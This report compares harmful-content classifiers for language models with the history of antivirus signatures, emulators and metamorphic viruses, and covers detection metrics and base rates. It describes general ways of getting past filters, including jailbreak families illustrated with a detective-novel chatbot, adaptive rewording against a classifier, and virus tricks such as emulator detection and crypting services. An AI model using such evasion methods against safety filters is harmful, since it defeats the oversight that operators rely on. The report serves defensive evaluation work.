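# Harmful-content classifiers trained on synthetic attacks: do they catch new kinds of attack where antivirus signatures did not?

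## What counts as a new attack, and how detection is measured

Companies that offer language models to the public often add filters. One such filter is a harmful-content classifier, a model that scores a prompt, a response or a whole exchange for harm so that the company can block it or send it to a reviewer. The classifier learns from examples labelled harmful or harmless. Real examples of serious misuse are hard to find, so many developers have another language model write synthetic ones. This report calls that model, together with its prompts and settings, the generator. It calls training synthetic-only when every harmful example comes from a generator.

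A classifier trained only on synthetic attacks may miss attacks unlike those its generator wrote. Antivirus software faced an earlier form of this problem. Early scanners searched files for bytes copied from known viruses, and they became less effective when virus writers produced programs that changed their own code. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Huang and colleagues, 2025) says that detectors of jailbreaks (inputs that try to make a model give help it should refuse) have the same job as antivirus software, "to prevent known attacks and hopefully detect new, unseen attacks". How well they detect new attacks depends on what counts as new and how detection is measured.

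### Signatures and trained classifiers

A signature is a pattern of bytes that an analyst takes from a known malicious program and a scanner looks for in other files. Griffin, Schneider and colleagues describe two kinds used by the antivirus company Symantec in the late 2000s in *Automatic Generation of String Signatures for Malware Detection*. A hash signature is a fingerprint of an entire file and typically matches only that file. A string signature is a short run of bytes, 48 in their system, that can match many variants of one malware family. A variant is a new instance with somewhat different code.

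Signatures could catch variants that analysts had not yet seen, because a string signature matched every variant that kept the same bytes. But virus writers could change those bytes. Griffin and colleagues concede that even hand-made string signatures were generally easy to evade, because they often matched things like the virus author's name or the text of a pop-up message. Polymorphic viruses encrypt themselves differently in each copy, which left scanners few fixed bytes to match.

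A trained classifier learns from labelled examples how to score any input, rather than storing such a pattern. It therefore classifies even an input that nobody has seen before as harmful or harmless, depending on which examples the input resembles.

In an early experiment, published in 2001 as *Data Mining Methods for Detection of New Malicious Executables*, Schultz, Eskin and colleagues compared a signature scanner with trained classifiers. They split 4,266 programs into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and rotated the groups. The scanner caught all the malicious programs in the training set and 33.75% of the unseen ones, with no false alarms. The most sensitive classifier, which weighed how often each byte sequence occurred in malicious and in clean programs, caught 97.76% of the unseen malicious programs and wrongly flagged 6.01% of the clean ones. The scanner presumably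 caught a third of the unseen programs because they shared code with programs it was trained on. Shared code may also have raised the classifier's detection rate. Schultz and colleagues describe no step that kept relatives of a training program out of the test group, so many of the unseen programs may have been new variants of familiar ones.

Many people expect the same advantage for language models, which is plausible as a tendency. *SoK* (2025), a survey of jailbreak filters, argues that fixed rules falter on novel jailbreaks while trained classifiers capture more complex patterns and generalise better. But a classifier can learn any difference that happens to separate the harmful training examples from the harmless ones. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, points out that a classifier may reach a near-perfect score by learning that text in the format of one jailbreak collection is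 malicious and text in the format of office e-mail is not. Similarly, if a single generator wrote all the harmful examples and people wrote the harmless ones, the classifier may partly have learned to recognise the generator's prose.

Classifiers differ in how much of their training data is synthetic. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations instead of its text. The probe learned from more than a million labelled pieces of conversation. Much of this data came from conversations in which one language model attacked a target model, changing its approach whenever the target refused. A language model then divided the transcripts and labelled each piece. The training data also included material from outside vendors and from deployment, so it was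 heavily but not entirely synthetic. The constitutional classifiers of January 2025, which learned from text that a language model wrote to fit a set of written rules, come closer to purely synthetic training.

### Five ways for an attack to be new

Suppose a publisher runs a chatbot about detective novels, and the chatbot must never reveal the murderer. Its classifier was trained on examples from one generator, and in all of them a reader pretends to be someone else, as in "I am the proofreader, remind me how the last chapter ends."

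An attack family is a group of attacks that share one method of disguise or persuasion. A new variant of a known family changes the words but keeps the method. For example, pretending to hold a job at the publisher is one method, so a reader who claims a different job, such as the author's translator, is using a new variant of the same family.

A new family uses a different method. For example, the reader drops the pretence and asks for the murderer's name one letter at a time. Detecting attacks from a family that was absent from training is called out-of-family generalisation, and it is the nearest counterpart to what signatures could not do. Testers have to define "absent" strictly. *DARWIN* (2026) develops an attacking model and a guard model (a separate language model that serves as the classifier) against each other. It reserves some families for the final test and keeps them out of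 the attacker's development, the validation runs and the guard's training. These families are "unseen" only within that project's own training pipeline. If a guard is built on a general-purpose language model, that model's original training data may have included descriptions of a well-known jailbreak.

Text from a new generator is the same kind of attack written by a different model. For example, a second language model might produce the same proofreader requests with longer sentences and more apologies. *TRACE* (2026) reports a similar test, in which detectors were trained on one model's responses and tested on another's. Their F1 (a score from 0 to 1 that rewards both catching harmful text and being right when flagging) stayed within 0.055 of the score from training on the tested model's own responses. That loss is small, but the test stayed within one benchmark, and the training text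 was still run through the target model to produce fresh activations.

An attack in a new harm domain applies a familiar method to a new subject, as when readers use the proofreader story to obtain discount codes. A classifier can fail here by flagging harmless texts as well as by missing attacks. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) reports on probes that were trained on one safety dataset and tested on others, which differed in style and in their definition of permissible content. With the threshold unchanged, the probes caught a large share of the harmful texts, but many of the texts they flagged were harmless.

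The last kind is an attack that someone changes in response to the classifier. For example, a blocked reader guesses that "murderer" was the trigger, writes "the guilty party" instead, and keeps editing until a version passes. An attacker who uses this feedback is adaptive, whether they stay inside a known family or invent a new one. *MechAudit-40* (2026), a study of detectors across 40 attack mechanisms, tests transfer to unseen mechanisms only against attackers who do not adapt, and treats robustness to adaptive attackers as a separate matter. Fomin likewise regards the two tests as complementary.

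A good result on one of these five does not show how a classifier will do on the other four. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested the same kinds of classifier in three ways. On attacks from familiar sources, a lightweight classifier based on word and character counts came within one percentage point of a fine-tuned language model in F1. On attacks from sources absent from training, every lightweight classifier scored below 0.43, and 72% of the attacks were confidently classified as harmless. On familiar attacks with altered spelling and invisible characters, the lightweight classifier beat the language model by more than 26 points. Anyone who ran only the spelling test would have chosen a classifier that fails on new sources.

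### Error rates, thresholds and AUC

The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that a classifier flags. The false negative rate is the share of harmful inputs that it misses. The detection rate is the share of harmful inputs that it catches, so a classifier that misses 5% of attacks has a detection rate of 95%.

Most classifiers produce a score, and the operator chooses a threshold above which the system acts. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more innocent people, so a detection rate means little without its false positive rate. Schultz and colleagues suggested that a mail server's operator might accept 65.62% detection to keep false positives at 0.39%, while a high-security site might prefer 98.79% detection despite 8.87% false positives. Researchers usually fix the false positive rate first, by scoring a set of harmless examples and setting the threshold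 so that only the permitted share scores above it. Alfano and colleagues allowed their probe to flag at most 5% of a deliberately difficult set of harmless conversations, and it then detected 93.1% of harmful pieces. Piet and colleagues compared detectors at a false positive rate of 1%, where Meta's PromptGuard missed 13.1% of jailbreaks and their own best detector missed 0.2%.

A threshold is reliable only if the harmless examples used to set it resemble those the detector will see in use. In *Beyond AUROC* (2026), Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues used curated instructions to set thresholds for a 5% false positive rate. At its threshold, one detector flagged 12% to 27% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the language model it was reading. Harmless prompts that sound alarming are even harder to classify correctly. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language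 Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes flagged 29% to 42% of them when the cut-off was a 50% estimated probability of harm.

Researchers often avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random harmful input above a random harmless one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. The AUC shows whether a classifier has picked up any signal, but it can be badly misleading about how many attacks a filter would stop. For one family of attacks that rely on an added suffix, Tehabsim and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.918 but a detection rate of 0.2% with the threshold set for 5% false positives.

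The two figures are compatible. An AUC of 0.918 means that an attack from this family outscored, on average, about 92% of harmless prompts, but it had to outscore roughly 95% to be flagged. If nearly all the attacks score just below that threshold, the AUC is high even though the filter catches almost none of them. A small change in the threshold can then greatly change the detection rate. On another language model, detection of the same family rose from 11.4% to 100% as the false positive rate went from 5.4% to 7.6%.

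### When attacks are rare

The remaining difficulty is arithmetic, which an example with invented numbers can illustrate. A service handles a million exchanges a day, of which 100 are attacks. Its classifier has a false positive rate of 0.1%. It detects 99% of attacks from families it was trained on and 40% of attacks from other families.

| Invented day's attacks | Harmless exchanges flagged | Attacks stopped | Attacks that get through | Share of flags that are attacks |
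|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 from known families | about 1,000 | 99 | 1 | 9.0% |
| 80 known, 20 unseen | about 1,000 | about 87 | about 13 | 8.0% |
| 100 from unseen families | about 1,000 | 40 | 60 | 3.8% |

The filter flags about a thousand harmless exchanges every day, however many attacks there are, because the false positive rate depends only on harmless traffic. If each exchange comes from a different person, a thousand innocent users are flagged daily. When the attacks change from familiar families to unseen ones, the number that get through rises from 1 to 60, but the total number of flags falls only from about 1,099 to 1,040. An operator who watched only that total would be unlikely to notice the change. On the mixed day, unseen families supply a fifth of the attacks but 12 of the roughly 13 that succeed. Attackers can also try again. If attempts were independent, which they rarely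 are, a person using a familiar method would need a hundred tries on average to get one attack through, and a person using an unseen method would need fewer than two.

The share of flags that are attacks is the precision. Write π for the share of traffic that is attacks, T for the detection rate and F for the false positive rate:

precision = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

When π is tiny, the harmless term makes up most of the denominator. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about computer intrusions. He imagined a small installation with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each touching ten records. Even a detector that missed nothing would need a false positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. He thought that a guard who mostly saw false alarms would soon learn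 to ignore every alarm.

The AUC does not reflect this, because it does not depend on how common attacks are. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) considers a hypothetical defence that stops 90% of attacks and interrupts 1% of harmless interactions. Its precision is 47.6% when one interaction in a hundred is an attack and 0.9% when one in ten thousand is, but its AUC is the same in both cases. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) studied a working detector with an AUC of 0.879 and calculated that, if 2% of sessions were attacks, it would raise 12.2 false alerts for every true one. They also audited eleven published evaluations. Attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

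## 1987 to 1996: scanners that matched known bytes, and viruses that changed them

The first viruses that infected program files on PCs spread identical copies of themselves, so a signature taken from one sample could find every other copy. Nachenberg (1997), in *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution*, describes the first antivirus products as "glorified string-searching programs". Nachenberg worked for Symantec, and most surviving accounts of the period come from people like him, who wrote scanners and knew the problem first-hand but also had products to sell.

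### Strings, wildcards and analysts' time

The early lists of byte patterns were short enough to print in a newsletter. In March 1990, Virus Bulletin published a pattern of 10 to 16 bytes for most known PC viruses. Readers could type these patterns into the search function of an ordinary disk utility.

An analyst also had to check that clean programs did not contain the chosen bytes. According to Alan Solomon's *A Brief History of PC Viruses*, the Dutch police sold a one-dollar program in 1989 to detect the Datacrime virus, but had to recall it and issue a second version because it raised false alarms on clean computers. Hardly anyone had the virus, so most of the alarms were presumably false.

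Each signature took an analyst time to produce, and the number of viruses grew quickly. Virus Bulletin knew of 14 PC viruses in July 1989 and 46 in January 1990. Solomon, whose company sold an early scanner, counted about 1,000 by the end of 1991. He calculated that a researcher who needed a day to analyze a virus could handle 250 a year, and one who needed an hour could handle 2,000. A beginner might spend a week on a simple virus that an expert could finish in 15 minutes, but Solomon thought there were only 10 to 15 first-class experts in the world. Many vendors had no such expert and took their strings from Virus Bulletin, IBM's scanner or a competitor's product.

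An analyst could make one signature cover several versions of a virus by adding wildcards, positions where any byte matches. A simple wildcard stands for a single byte, so it helps when a virus changes one instruction and leaves the rest in place. A variable-length wildcard skips a stretch of unknown length, so it also works when extra instructions are inserted between the familiar ones. Fridrik Skulason notes in *The Evolution of Polymorphic Viruses* that the design of some scanners ruled out variable-length wildcards, and that virus writers could easily defeat such wildcards anyway, for example by reordering the instructions.

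### Encrypted viruses and the 1260 virus

Cascade, a virus that a German programmer wrote in 1987, encrypted most of its own code, called the body. A short routine at the front, the decryptor, decrypted the body when the infected program ran. The encryption key depended partly on the length of the infected file, so copies in files of different lengths looked different. The encryption and decryptor together form a wrapper around the body.

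Nachenberg presents encryption as the virus writers' response to scanners. That explanation may not fit Cascade, since Solomon found the purpose of its encryption unclear and dates the first antivirus vendors to 1988. Encryption did not stop string scanning, because every copy of Cascade carried the same decryptor and analysts took their signature from it.

But decryptors were short, often with little more than 10 to 15 distinctive bytes, and a short signature is more likely to appear by chance in a clean file. Frans Veldman recalls in *Emulators for Generic Decryptors* that scanners reduced this risk by looking for the signature only at the exact place where the decryptor should be. Some products also looked beneath the encryption, a technique called x-raying. If a virus's body is known to begin with "VIRUS" and the file has "WJSVT" at that point, each letter has moved one place along the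 alphabet, and the scanner can undo the shift and read the rest. This worked because many viruses used encryption of roughly that strength. It failed against several layers of encryption, or against an operation that the scanner's author had not provided for.

The 1260 virus of 1990 varied the decryptor as well. Mark Washburn built it from an older virus, Vienna, whose code had appeared in a book. Each time 1260 copied itself, it inserted a random number of irrelevant instructions among the working ones and sometimes reordered the working ones. Skulason analysed it for Virus Bulletin and found that the longest sequence common to all infected files was three bytes, far too short for a signature. (Solomon puts it at two.) In the newsletter's list of patterns, the entry for 1260 reads "No search pattern is possible".

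Skulason could still describe how to detect 1260. Every infected file began with a jump to a point 1,260 bytes before its end, and the same few working instructions always appeared, in some order, within the first 39 bytes of the virus. Turning those two facts into a test took a programmer, so a vendor that only collected strings could not do it. Solomon says many products still missed Washburn's viruses two years later. This did little harm at the time, because 1260 was not infectious enough to spread.

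### How choices multiply

An oligomorphic virus chooses among a limited set of decryptors, which Virus Bulletin's *Solving the metamorphic puzzle* (2006) describes as a "varying, but finite number". Whale, a large and elaborate virus that appeared in late 1990, took some researchers weeks to unravel, but a couple of dozen search strings were enough to detect it. A polymorphic virus varies its decryptor far more widely.

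An invented example shows how a virus writer can increase the number of forms from a few dozen to more than a list can hold. Suppose a decryptor has five working steps, and the virus makes each of the choices below independently whenever it copies itself.

| Invented choice | Alternatives | Different decryptors so far |
|---|---|---|
| Where the processor keeps its place in the body | 3 | 3 |
| Where it keeps the key | 4 | 12 |
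| Which arithmetic operation unscrambles each byte | 3 | 36 |
| Order of the steps | 6 | 216 |
| Four equivalent ways to write each of the five steps | 1,024 | 221,184 |
| One of ten fillers, including none, in each of five gaps | 100,000 | about 22 billion |

An analyst could cover the first four choices with 216 strings, but covering all six would take 22 billion. Variable-length wildcards can skip the fillers, which removes the last row but still leaves 221,184 strings. At 16 bytes each, they would fill about 3.5 million bytes, and a PC running DOS had 640 kilobytes for the scanner and everything else.

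A list also gives a false impression of success if it is tested on the samples used to compile it. Skulason describes an antivirus company that obtained the samples of a polymorphic virus that a magazine was going to use in a product review. The company apparently added strings for those samples, and its product scored 100%. Later examination showed that the product detected only 5% of the virus's forms. A test on fresh copies would have revealed that the product had no general description of the virus.

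### Mutation engines

Tequila, a polymorphic virus from Switzerland, spread widely from April 1991. A few scanners detected it by May, but the major ones did not all do so reliably until September. Solomon explains why detecting 99% of infected files was not enough. The user deletes those files, and the virus spreads again from the 1% that the scanner missed. Each clean-up removes only the files the scanner recognises, so the missed ones accumulate. Eventually the scanner cannot detect any of the infected files left on the disk, and the user believes that the virus has gone.

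In January 1992 a Bulgarian virus writer who called himself Dark Avenger released the Mutation Engine, or MtE. This ready-made component came with a sample virus and directions for attaching it to other viruses, so a person who could write only a simple virus could now make it polymorphic. Washburn had mostly inserted filler among working instructions that stayed the same, but MtE also generated new working instructions.

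Antivirus companies built detectors for the engine's output. *A Discussion of Polymorphism* gives antivirus researcher Vesselin Bontchev's preliminary results for one MtE virus. McAfee's scanner missed 0.04% of its forms, F-Prot missed 0.14% and Solomon's own product missed 7.86%. Bontchev regarded anything short of 100% detection as close to complete failure, since one missed file could start the infection again.

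Sharing an engine also had a disadvantage for virus writers. A scanner that could detect one MtE virus could detect the others fairly easily, including viruses that no analyst had yet seen. In the terms used above for jailbreaks, viruses wrapped by the same engine belonged to a single attack family because they shared a method of disguise. Solomon thought this was why only a dozen or two viruses ever used MtE. Writers built other engines instead, and some were harder to detect without false alarms. By mid-1996, according to Symantec's *Understanding and Managing Polymorphic Viruses*, researchers knew of 50 engines. Polymorphic viruses still made up only about 5% of the more than 8,000 known viruses, and Symantec had found just 20 of them in circulation.

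### Rules written for one family

The detectors for MtE relied on rules about how the engine built its decryptors. In one method that Skulason describes, the scanner initially treats the file as infected and checks the code one instruction at a time. It clears the file if it finds an instruction that the engine could never have produced, and reports an infection if it reaches the end of the decryptor without finding one.

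Rules can be far shorter than a list because they treat each choice separately. Each choice therefore adds only a few alternatives to check, even though it multiplies the number of possible decryptors. In the invented example, a program would have to check for only 3 + 4 + 3 + 6 + 20 + 10 = 46 alternatives to recognise all 22 billion decryptors.

Such rules took a great deal of work, and Symantec says that a single polymorphic virus could occupy a company for days or months. The rules also raised more false alarms as engines became more varied, because some innocent program was bound to look like a possible decryptor. False alarms were a problem only for the defenders. A virus often used a loose rule to recognise files it had already infected, and if the rule mistook a clean file for an infected one, the virus just left that file alone.

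The greatest limitation was that rules for one engine generalised hardly at all to new families built on a different engine, though they generalised extremely well to unseen output of the same one. Skulason writes that detecting one polymorphic virus "does not make it any easier to detect another". Veldman recalls when new polymorphic viruses arrived almost daily, and each required another set of rules.

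### Running the file until the body appeared

Around 1993 several companies, working separately and in secret, found a way to avoid most of this work. Every polymorphic virus of the time had to decrypt its body before it could do anything, and the body was the same in every copy. A scanner could therefore let the virus decrypt itself and then check the body for known bytes. Nachenberg calls this method generic decryption.

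The scanner loads the suspect file into an emulator, a program that imitates a PC's processor, memory and operating system. The file's instructions run there one by one, without access to the real machine. If the file is infected, the virus's decryptor writes the unscrambled body into the emulated memory. The scanner tracks which parts of that memory have changed and searches them at intervals for ordinary signatures. When it finds one, it can also identify the exact virus.

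Emulators made the number of possible decryptors almost irrelevant. A decryptor might take any of 22 billion forms, but every form had to produce the same virus body, which one string was enough to match. Virus writers could spend weeks on a new engine, and Veldman says he then needed about a minute to make a signature. He also admits that companies kept the emulators secret as long as they could, while virus writers went on improving decryptors that nobody was still trying to match.

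Generic decryption let a scanner detect a known body inside a wrapper that no analyst had studied, which family-specific rules could not do. It could not alone identify an unknown body, so an analyst still had to obtain a sample of each new virus and extract a signature. Veldman reports that scanners could get around this by applying heuristics, which are general rules about suspicious code, to the decrypted body. He says that a well-designed scanner could detect up to 80% of new viruses this way, but he describes no test and gives no false positive rate, so the figure is little more than a leading developer's view of what was possible.

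Filters for language models are a partial parallel. A classifier that reads the model's answer can ignore much of the disguise in the request, because the answer must contain the harmful information to be useful to the attacker. The parallel is limited because an attacker can also ask the model to disguise its answer, and two harmful answers need not share any fixed wording.

### When to stop, and what the emulator got wrong

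An emulator is much slower than a real processor, and most files are clean, so the scanner needed a rule for when to stop emulating each one. Nachenberg writes that emulating each program for five minutes would catch almost all polymorphic viruses, but no ordinary user would wait that long. If the scanner stopped after 15 instructions, a little filler at the start of the decryptor could hide the virus. He compares the problem to Alan Turing's proof that no program can always determine whether another program will ever finish.

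In Symantec's example of the rules that scanners used, each file starts with an assumed 10% probability of infection, and emulation continues while the figure is above zero. A calculation whose result the program throws away adds 1.2 points, because decryptors often contain pointless arithmetic. A request to the operating system subtracts 15 points, because viruses rarely make one before they have decrypted themselves. A file that makes such a request at the start therefore falls below zero, and the scanner stops emulating it. Virus writers discovered rules of this kind. A virus called FinishPoly made many system requests and ignored the results, apparently just to make scanners treat it as an ordinary program.

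Symantec warns that adjusting rules tuned to detect 500 viruses so that they catch 5 new ones might make them miss 10 of the original 500. Its own system, Striker, gave each polymorphic virus or engine a separate profile and stopped emulating a file once its behaviour fitted none of them. This let analysts add a profile without affecting the others, and it made scans faster. But the system again depended on knowledge of particular families. If a known body came inside an unfamiliar wrapper, the file might fit no profile, and Striker would presumably stop emulating it before the body appeared.

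Some viruses were slow to emulate even when the scanner was right to continue. Veldman's example is SMEG, whose decryptor could contain 2,000 instructions and ran all of them to decrypt a single byte, so exposing a body of about 2,000 bytes took 4 million emulated instructions.

Other viruses took control only after the infected program had executed some of its own instructions. Nachenberg and his colleague Alex Haddox gave Positron as an example in Virus Bulletin in August 1996. A scanner emulating the program would find normal code and stop before reaching the virus. They also imagined a virus that decrypted itself on only one run in ten, depending on the contents of the computer's memory. It could still spread, but no emulator could reliably detect it.

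Virus writers also looked for differences between the emulator and a real PC. One virus read the clock twice. Early emulators returned the same time for both reads, which never happened on a real machine, and the virus then quit without decrypting itself. Developers fixed this by making the emulated clock advance. A virus called Cryptor was harder to handle because its decryptor relied on a detail of multiplication that differed between Intel's 386 and Pentium processors. Many copies made on one processor crashed on the other, so a scanner could miss working copies if it emulated the wrong chip.

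Developers could usually repair the emulator after each of these attacks, though the repairs slowed it somewhat. Nachenberg judged in 1997 that polymorphic viruses were "under control", although he conceded that generic decryption could not detect entire classes of them. Ször and Ferrie later largely agreed, writing that most products could handle polymorphic viruses fairly easily but that some scanners had not survived them. This method of detection depended on the virus body staying the same from copy to copy. When Skulason surveyed the field in the mid-1990s, he knew of no virus that replaced its own instructions with equivalent ones in each copy, and he listed such viruses, later called metamorphic, as only a theoretical possibility.

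## 1997 to 2014: viruses that rewrote themselves, and the limits of matching

Generic decryption relied on a constant virus body, and a metamorphic virus has none. It rewrites its own instructions each time it copies itself, so two copies do the same work with different code. Running one copy in an emulator reveals only that copy's version.

### Viruses without a constant body

The early Windows examples changed little. Ször and Ferrie (2001), in *Hunting for Metamorphic*, describe Regswap, a virus from December 1998 that varied only its registers, the small slots where a processor holds the values it is working on. The instructions and their order stayed the same, so a signature with wildcards in the right places could still match them. Ghost, from May 2000, shuffled its ten subroutines, which gave 10!, or 3,628,800, possible arrangements. Signatures could still catch it because the code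 inside each subroutine stayed intact.

Evol, from July 2000, replaced instructions with equivalent ones and put filler between them. It also disguised its constants, the fixed numbers an analyst might otherwise use in a signature. For example, where one copy stored the number 12, a later copy might store 5 and then add 7. Signatures based on such numbers failed after the third generation of copies. Zperm, from the same year, scattered jumps through its code and never assembled an unchanging version of itself. Ször and Ferrie concluded that no search string could find it in files or in memory.

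Zmist, which a Russian virus writer released in 2001, was also hard to locate. It took a program apart, moved the code aside, inserted its own instructions in the gaps and rebuilt the file. Ször and Ferrie saw no infected program crash in their tests.

Scanners could still detect these viruses by checking for features other than fixed bytes. When Zmist encrypted itself, it enlarged one section of the infected program by at least 32 kilobytes in memory but not on disk, and a scanner could look for that mismatch. Some harmless compressed programs had the same mismatch, so the check raised false alarms. Puron, another Windows virus, always ran the same core instructions in the same order, so a scanner could look for that sequence and ignore the filler. ACG, a DOS virus, varied even more, but when copies of one type made a certain request to the operating system, two registers always held the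 same values. An emulator could check for those values.

Like the rules for polymorphic engines, such checks required close study of one virus. Most scanners still missed ACG from time to time, even though product tests regularly included it. Ször and Ferrie expected metamorphic worms to cause major problems on company networks, and tools for making such programs became easy to find. Stamp and Wong, in *Hunting for Metamorphic Engines*, mention a website with more than 150 virus and worm generators. But criminals could also get unrecognisable files without using malware that rewrote itself.

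### Repackaging on the attacker's server

A packer compresses or encrypts a finished program and attaches a short routine that restores the program when someone runs it. The packed file looks nothing like the original, but the program behaves the same. Ordinary software companies also use packers, so a scanner cannot treat every packed file as malicious.

Krebs on Security (2014) describes how criminals turned repackaging into a paid service called crypting. The service scans a customer's malware with all the antivirus products on the market. If any product detects the file, the service encrypts it differently and scans it again, repeating this until none does. In the most automated operations, a program collects the malware from the customer's server at set intervals, repackages it, puts it back and sends the customer an instant message. Anyone who opened a malicious attachment in the first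 12 to 24 hours of a spam campaign therefore had "an excellent chance" of receiving a file their antivirus would miss.

A polymorphic virus carried its engine in every copy, so an analyst with one sample could study how it produced the others. A crypting service keeps the engine on its own server and gives victims only the output. If the server repackages the malware for every download, each victim gets a unique file, and a hash signature made from one victim's file won't match any other victim's.

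Crypting services were adaptive attackers because they used scan results to choose which files to release. A product's overall detection rate was therefore a poor guide to the danger from new files. A scanner might detect 99% of all the malware ever collected but almost none of the malware released that day, because the service had discarded every version that the scanner detected.

The number of files grew enormously. NCC Group's *The demise of signature based antivirus* (2013) reports that one vendor kept over 20 million signatures for a single product, and that the antivirus company Sophos saw 54 million new samples in 2011. It also gives a rate of 15,000 a day, presumably a misprint for 150,000. By Solomon's estimate, a fast analyst could handle 2,000 viruses a year, so 54 million samples would have occupied 27,000 analysts for a year. Many of the samples were presumably repackaged copies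 of a much smaller number of programs, but analysts or software still had to identify them as copies.

### Three theoretical results

Fred Cohen argued before the antivirus industry existed that no detector could be perfect. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, treats a virus as a program that infects other programs, and supposes that a procedure, D, can correctly tell whether any program is a virus. An attacker could write a program that runs D on itself and then does the opposite of D's result. If D classifies the program as a virus, it infects nothing, so it is not a virus. If D classifies it as not a virus, it infects other programs, so it is one. D is wrong in both cases, so no procedure can be right about every program.

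The proof applies only to detectors that must never make a mistake. If a scanner calls Cohen's contradictory program a virus, the program infects nothing, and the scanner has raised a false alarm. Cohen himself suggested accepting some false alarms and some missed viruses to catch a large number. He also observed that one can build a scheme to detect any particular virus and a virus to evade any particular scheme. 3OHA's *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024) pairs his proof with a later proof that undetectable viruses exist, which also concerns detectors that make no errors.

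In 2003 Diomidis Spinellis studied a more realistic problem that scanners usually face, deciding whether a file is a mutation of a known virus of limited length. He proved in *Reliable Identification of Bounded-Length Viruses Is NP-Complete* that doing this without error is NP-complete. No known method solves every case of an NP-complete problem in a manageable time as the cases get larger, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

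His proof uses another NP-complete problem, deciding whether any choice of true and false values makes a given logical formula true. He constructs a virus that carries such a formula, a counter, and a record of whether any choice has worked so far. Each new copy reads the counter's binary digits as true and false values, tries them in the formula, updates the record and adds one to the counter. For the formula "(x₀ or x₁) and not x₀", the virus tries all four choices in four generations and succeeds when x₀ is false and x₁ is true. If a detector could always tell quickly whether a file whose record shows success might descend from the original virus, it could also tell quickly whether the formula had a solution.

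A scanner can stop this virus without solving the formula. Spinellis pointed out that it could flag every file containing the virus's copying routine, whatever the counter and the record hold. The scan would finish quickly and would be wrong only about files that looked like the virus but that it could never have produced. He worried more that heavy mutation would leave only very short patterns to search for. He noted that an 18-gigabyte disk full of music files is likely to contain any given four-byte pattern by chance.

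The third result comes from experiments on shellcode, which is code that an attacker injects into a running program through a flaw. As with viruses, an engine can encrypt shellcode and vary the decryptor. In *On the Infeasibility of Modeling Polymorphic Shellcode* (2007), Song, Locasto and colleagues generated 10,000 decryptors with each of six engines and scored how widely the bytes varied, on a scale where random bytes score 1. The engines scored between 0.07 and 0.91. The weakest left long runs of fixed bytes in every decryptor, and even CLET, which scored 0.63, left a nine-byte string that a signature could match. But these fixed bytes differed between engines, so a signature for one engine did not help against the others.

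They then searched for ten-byte sequences that modify nearby code when they run, which is a decryptor's core task. After several weeks they had found about two million and were still finding more, and the bytes in these sequences were distributed almost as evenly as random bytes. Song and colleagues concluded that defenders would do better to model normal traffic than attacks.

The two million sequences are good evidence against relying on lists of byte patterns or on byte statistics, but not proof, because they are a tiny sample of the 2⁸⁰ possible ones. Decryptors can still be recognised, since the search itself did so by running each candidate in an emulator and tracking what the candidate wrote to memory. *Generic Detection of Code Injection Attacks* describes a detector that examines network traffic in a similar way and needs no signature for any particular attack.

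None of the three results gives an error rate. Cohen and Spinellis considered the hardest programs an attacker could write, and Song and colleagues measured how varied one kind of code could be. The share of attacks a scanner misses depends on which files people actually receive, so someone has to measure it.

### Freezing the definitions

Antivirus testers used retrospective tests to measure how well products detected new malware. They stopped updating a product on a chosen day, which froze its definitions (the signatures and rules that the vendor distributes), and then tried it on malware that first appeared later. The vendor could not have made signatures from those files, so the product detected them only if they resembled older malware or triggered a general rule.

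For its *Retrospective / Proactive Test February 2011* (2011), AV-Comparatives froze 12 products on 22 February and had them scan 9,177 malicious files that spread soon afterwards, without an internet connection. G Data detected the most, 61%, and raised 18 false alarms on clean files. Sophos detected the least, 23%, with 4 false alarms. A product from Qihoo raised 104 false alarms but detected only 34%. The false alarm figures are counts, not rates, so they are useful only for comparing the products with one another.

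The same products did far better on malware that was already in circulation. Virus Bulletin's *AV-Comparatives unveils latest on-demand results* (2011) reports that G Data and Trustport, with current definitions, each detected more than 99% of over 400,000 samples. On the new malware, G Data detected 61% and Trustport 38%.

The choice of products and files affects such scores. Eight vendors, including Symantec and McAfee, chose not to appear in the retrospective report, and some of them may have done badly. The testers also picked widespread malware, which probably lowered the scores, because malware that scanners recognise from the first day has less chance to spread.

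The next year's results show how much test design affects the scores. In AV-Comparatives' *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2012* (2012), scanning alone detected between 47% and 95% of 4,138 new samples. The testers had collected the malware over about one day and kept only one sample of each variant, which they say raised the scores, so the increase is weak evidence that the products had improved. Virus Bulletin's *VB100 comparative review* (2013) describes a similar test that covered ten days in two five-day parts.

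The files in a frozen test are all new to the products, but they may belong to known families. AV-Comparatives reported one score for all the new files, without separating new variants of known families from families that no vendor had seen. Its results therefore cannot show how well the products detected malware from unseen families.

### Behaviour, reputation and cloud lookups

In addition to scanning and heuristics, many products monitored running programs and stopped those that did something suspicious. In the 2012 test, this raised PC Tools' score from 53% to 82% and Bitdefender's from 82% to 97%, but added nothing for G Data or ESET. Behaviour monitoring also works only after the malware has started. In several cases, a product warned about some of the malware's actions but failed to prevent the rest, and AV-Comparatives did not count these as successes.

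Reputation systems rate a file by signs such as how many people have it and how long it has existed. Repackaging can make a file more suspicious because nobody else has the same file, but a small company's new program can look suspicious for the same reason. In a cloud lookup, the product checks a file with the vendor's servers, so the vendor can share a new detection without waiting for the next update. AV-Comparatives objected that most cloud services still depended on lists of known malware and could seldom assess a new file. In June 2012, some products that relied heavily on the cloud still missed many of the samples from March.

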